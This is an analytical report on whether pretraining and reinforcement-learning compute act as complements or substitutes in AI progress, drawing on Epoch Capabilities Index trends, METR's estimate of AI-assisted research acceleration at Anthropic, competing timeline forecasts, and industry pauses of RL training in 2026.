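The table shows the same cases under three other assumptions, all starting from the same returns of 2 and 1. One adds a positive interaction of d = 0.2. The other two set the score to 3 ln F, where F is the constant-elasticity function, with an elasticity of 0.5 in one and 2 in the other.

| Growth in compute | Additive | Positive interaction | Low elasticity (0.5) | High elasticity (2) |
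|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 4 times a year, first year | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Both 4 times a year, fifth year | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| RL 100 times in one year, pretraining 4 times | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| The year after that, both 4 times | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| RL 4 times a year, pretraining fixed, first year | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| RL 4 times a year, pretraining fixed, fifth year | 0.33 | 0.33 | near 0 | 0.92 |
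| Pretraining 4 times a year, RL fixed, first year | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Pretraining 4 times a year, RL fixed, fifth year | 0.67 | 0.67 | near 0 | 0.98 |

The second and third columns of results both describe complements but give different forecasts. With the positive interaction, progress in the catch-up year is faster than on the additive reading, and some of the extra speed lasts because the additional RL has raised the return to pretraining. With the low elasticity, progress that year is slower because RL compute outgrows the base model and the return to RL falls. A forecaster who knows only that the inputs are complements can't tell whether to expect a large or small boost from RL.

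The high elasticity matters most when one input stops growing. Progress slows at first, but the growing input soon supplies nearly all the effective compute, and the pace recovers.

Other values of a and b change the numbers moderately. On the additive reading, the pace in the catch-up year is 2.2 if a and b are equal. If a is three times b, as in Ord's rule of thumb, the pace is 1.6, and stopping pretraining growth cuts the usual pace to a quarter. Better algorithms make all of these effects smaller. If they contribute as much as fourfold growth in both kinds of compute, total progress in the catch-up year is 1.4 times the usual rate.

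### When RL compute catches up

In May 2025, Epoch AI argued that the rapid growth of RL compute would soon have to end. OpenAI had used ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, which it released four months earlier. Epoch AI put the largest training runs at over 10^26 FLOPs and used Erdil's estimate of 6 × 10^23 for DeepSeek-R1 as a rough guide to the scale of RL.

That leaves a gap of about 170-fold. If RL compute grows tenfold every four months and the largest runs grow fourfold a year, the gap closes in about 11 months, or in 8 to 15 months if the tenfold increase takes three to five months. Epoch AI expected RL compute to catch up by 2026. After that, RL compute can grow only about as fast as total training compute, roughly fourfold a year. A developer that already splits its compute equally could at most double its RL compute by giving up pretraining.

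The forecast doesn't depend much on the starting figure. If R1's RL took a tenth of the compute Erdil estimated, which DeepSeek's own figures suggest is possible, the meeting point comes only about five months later.

The timing appears to have been about right for some developers. In Ord's judgement, Grok 4's RL compute had caught up with its pretraining compute by November 2025, and the post-training compute of Cursor's Composer 1.5 had caught up by February 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published the figures needed to check whether growth in their RL compute then slowed to fourfold a year.

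Epoch AI also suggested, more tentatively, that progress in reasoning models might slow after this point, but said it could continue if most of the gains had come from better data or algorithms.

### The record on the Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which pools many benchmarks, shows no such slowdown. Using data to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, improved by 6 points a year. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the rise sped up in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15.

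The best score has recently risen at a nearly constant rate of about 15 points a year. It rose by 13.4 points in the eleven months from o1-mini to GPT-5, and by 12.5 points in the ten months from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.

On the additive reading, a jump from 8 points a year to 14 or 15 is about what a hundredfold annual increase in RL compute would produce. But the pace should then have dropped back to about 8 once RL had caught up. The positive interaction in the table implies a smaller drop, from 14 to about 10. The low elasticity does not easily explain the jump, because it implies that progress in the catch-up year is only 1.3 times as fast as normal.

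A steady 14 or 15 points therefore fits the additive and multiplicative readings only if RL growth hasn't slowed yet or something else made up for the slowdown. New base models, better algorithms, or longer reasoning when the models answer questions may have done so in 2026.

It is also too early to rule out a slowdown using the index. If the pace had fallen to 8 points a year at the start of 2026, the expected best score by 9 June would have been about 159, compared with 162 on the old trend. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released that day, scored 162.5. This favours the old trend, but the 90 percent interval around the score runs from 159.3 to 165.8, so its lower end is close to the score expected under a slowdown.

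### Why the index can't separate the inputs

The index gives one growth rate, while pretraining, RL, inference and algorithms all contribute to it. At the rate derived in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points. If pretraining counts for twice as much as RL, then ten times the pretraining adds 10 points and ten times the RL adds 5. All three of these invented years would look the same on the index:

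| Growth in pretraining compute | Growth in RL compute | Gain from algorithms and inference | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100 times | 2.2 times | 15 |
| 4 times | 4 times | 2.5 times | 15 |
| 4 times | none | 4 times | 15 |

Ho's central guess is that software progress contributes a factor of ten each year, which would account for all 15 points without any growth in compute.

The timing of the acceleration also does little to show which reading is right. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) points out that developers began using more RL, more inference compute and long written reasoning within the same few months. It fitted eight kinds of trend to four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The best fit had separate straight lines for non-reasoning and reasoning models, with a one-off jump between them and a slope two to three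 times as steep for the reasoning models.

Those three measures mostly test maths and programming, where answers are easy to check. The fourth, WeirdML V2, allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and it showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their RL at that kind of task, but it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. If RL caused the faster trend, the index probably overstates how much progress has sped up on work that is harder to check.

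### New base models at OpenAI and Anthropic

A single developer's releases can be more informative than the industry's best score because they sometimes share a base model. OpenAI, for example, apparently kept the same base model from GPT-5 until GPT-5.5. In Epoch AI's data, the scores of the standard versions of OpenAI's models rose from 150.0 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 156.5 with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, or about 11 points a year.

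That is most of the frontier's overall rate of progress. This is evidence against the view that RL was already close to a ceiling on that base model, although continued pretraining, new algorithms and longer reasoning could also have contributed to the improvement.

If RL produces larger gains on a better base model, OpenAI's scores should have risen faster after GPT-5.5. They rose from 158.7 in April 2026 to 161.1 with GPT-5.6 Sol in July, which is again about 11 points a year. But the 90 percent intervals for these two scores are each more than 5 points wide, so we could easily miss a change in slope. OpenAI may also have changed how fast it was adding RL.

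In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could show a single step up at Mythos Preview and no other change in pace. On the additive reading, a larger base model would produce that pattern. When Anthropic's unreleased models are included, progress also speeds up, as it would if the new base model had made RL more productive.

A competing explanation for faster progress is that AI is helping with the research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's internal research for eleven weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on the company's own version of the index. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not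 cause this. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's guess that perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration is due to AI helping with the research, and that the speed-up is only 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models.

Even if total training compute grows steadily, a shift in how it is split between pretraining and RL could raise scores. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily conclude more than this.

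Anthropic interviewed the people involved in the earlier jump to Mythos Preview and said that the advances came without significant help from the AI models of the time, in a passage quoted by Forecasting AI Futures. Human research and a larger base model are therefore the likelier causes of that jump, whatever explains the later slope.

### What forecasters assume about training inputs

Ord expects some slowing in 2026 and an appreciable slowdown from 2027. In early 2026, he thought developers could increase RL compute about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and then perhaps tenfold again, since GPT-4.5 had shown that a much larger run was possible. At his conversion rate between the two, that hundredfold increase in RL compute equals about a 4.6-fold increase in pretraining compute. Pretraining compute growing fourfold a year would provide nearly as much improvement in one year, so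 on this view further RL scaling can add little.

Ord's forecast resembles the view that RL is a one-time boost, but he also expects most further gains from RL to depend on longer, costlier reasoning. Scores on a benchmark that ignores cost could therefore keep rising after practical progress had slowed. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching a given capability falls quickly, and that the data on RL scaling are limited.

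The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much faster progress. One of its milestones is an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) changed the dates only slightly but added two ways to estimate them, from AI companies' revenue and from how much AI speeds up programmers.

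The group's model combines all training inputs into effective compute. Each tenfold increase in training compute adds a constant number of points to the Capabilities Index, and software research currently adds a constant number each year. This is the additive reading with compute as a single figure, so it can't represent a year in which RL grows 100-fold and pretraining hardly grows. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that treating training compute as one number seems increasingly doubtful. Halstead adds that their inputs don't precisely account for a rumoured backlog of pretraining improvements, which could push progress in 2026 above the trend.

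METR's findings then changed the group's forecasts much more than any argument about training inputs had. thezvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that all the forecasters in the November update expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Lifland's median had been around 2030. The blogger puts the chance of this happening in 2027 at somewhat under half.

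Ord and the AI Futures forecasters disagree mainly about what happens when increases in training compute become harder to afford. Ord expects AI progress to slow as those increases shrink. The AI Futures forecasters expect AI-assisted research to find better algorithms fast enough to more than compensate. How pretraining and RL combine matters a good deal to Ord's forecast but much less to theirs, unless the new algorithms need a larger base model to work.

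### A limit on reinforcement learning alone

RL compute can also stop growing because developers choose to hold it back. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused deployment-focused RL training for two weeks for safety reasons, and it kept its largest planned RL run on hold until 28 August. The same month, Anthropic said it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

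A pause in RL as short as two weeks has little effect on the growth rates. On the additive reading, RL supplies a third of the progress when both inputs grow fourfold, so halting all RL for two weeks would set progress back by about five days. The pause could delay a particular model by the full two weeks, because RL comes near the end of its training.

The effect of a lasting limit on RL compute depends heavily on the reading. If RL compute stays fixed while pretraining compute grows, progress in the additive example is always a third slower than it would have been without the limit. With the positive interaction, progress is 39 percent slower in the first year and 64 percent slower by the fifth, because it would have been accelerating without the limit. With the low elasticity, progress from compute nearly stops within five years. With the high elasticity, the limit soon has almost no effect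 because developers can move their compute to pretraining, so a policy meant to slow progress would have to cover both stages.

### Observations that would separate the readings

The table lists four observations and the result each reading predicts. These predictions hold only if algorithms and the length of the models' reasoning stay the same.

| Observation | Multiplicative | Additive | Substitutive |
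|---|---|---|---|
| The same RL run on successively better base models | Gains grow | Gains stay equal | Gains shrink |
| A new, larger base, then the same growth in RL as before | A jump, then a steeper slope | A jump, then the same slope | A jump, then a shallower slope |
| RL growth falls to fourfold a year, like pretraining | Pace falls, but stays above its old level | Pace returns to its old level | Pace returns to its old level, after a larger boost |
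| One base kept for years while RL grows fourfold a year | Falls further behind rivals each year | Falls behind at a constant rate | Falls behind at first, then nearly keeps pace |

A ceiling would be easiest to see in the last case, where scores would stop rising no matter what the developer added. The first two comparisons depend on the score scale, so they are more convincing if the developer also reports how much RL compute each base model needs to reach the same score.

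Outsiders would need separate figures for pretraining and RL compute to make any of these comparisons. Leading developers could run the first one themselves, since they have their old base models and their current RL recipe, but they have reasons to keep the result private. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report, saying that revealing what drives Anthropic's progress would be commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.
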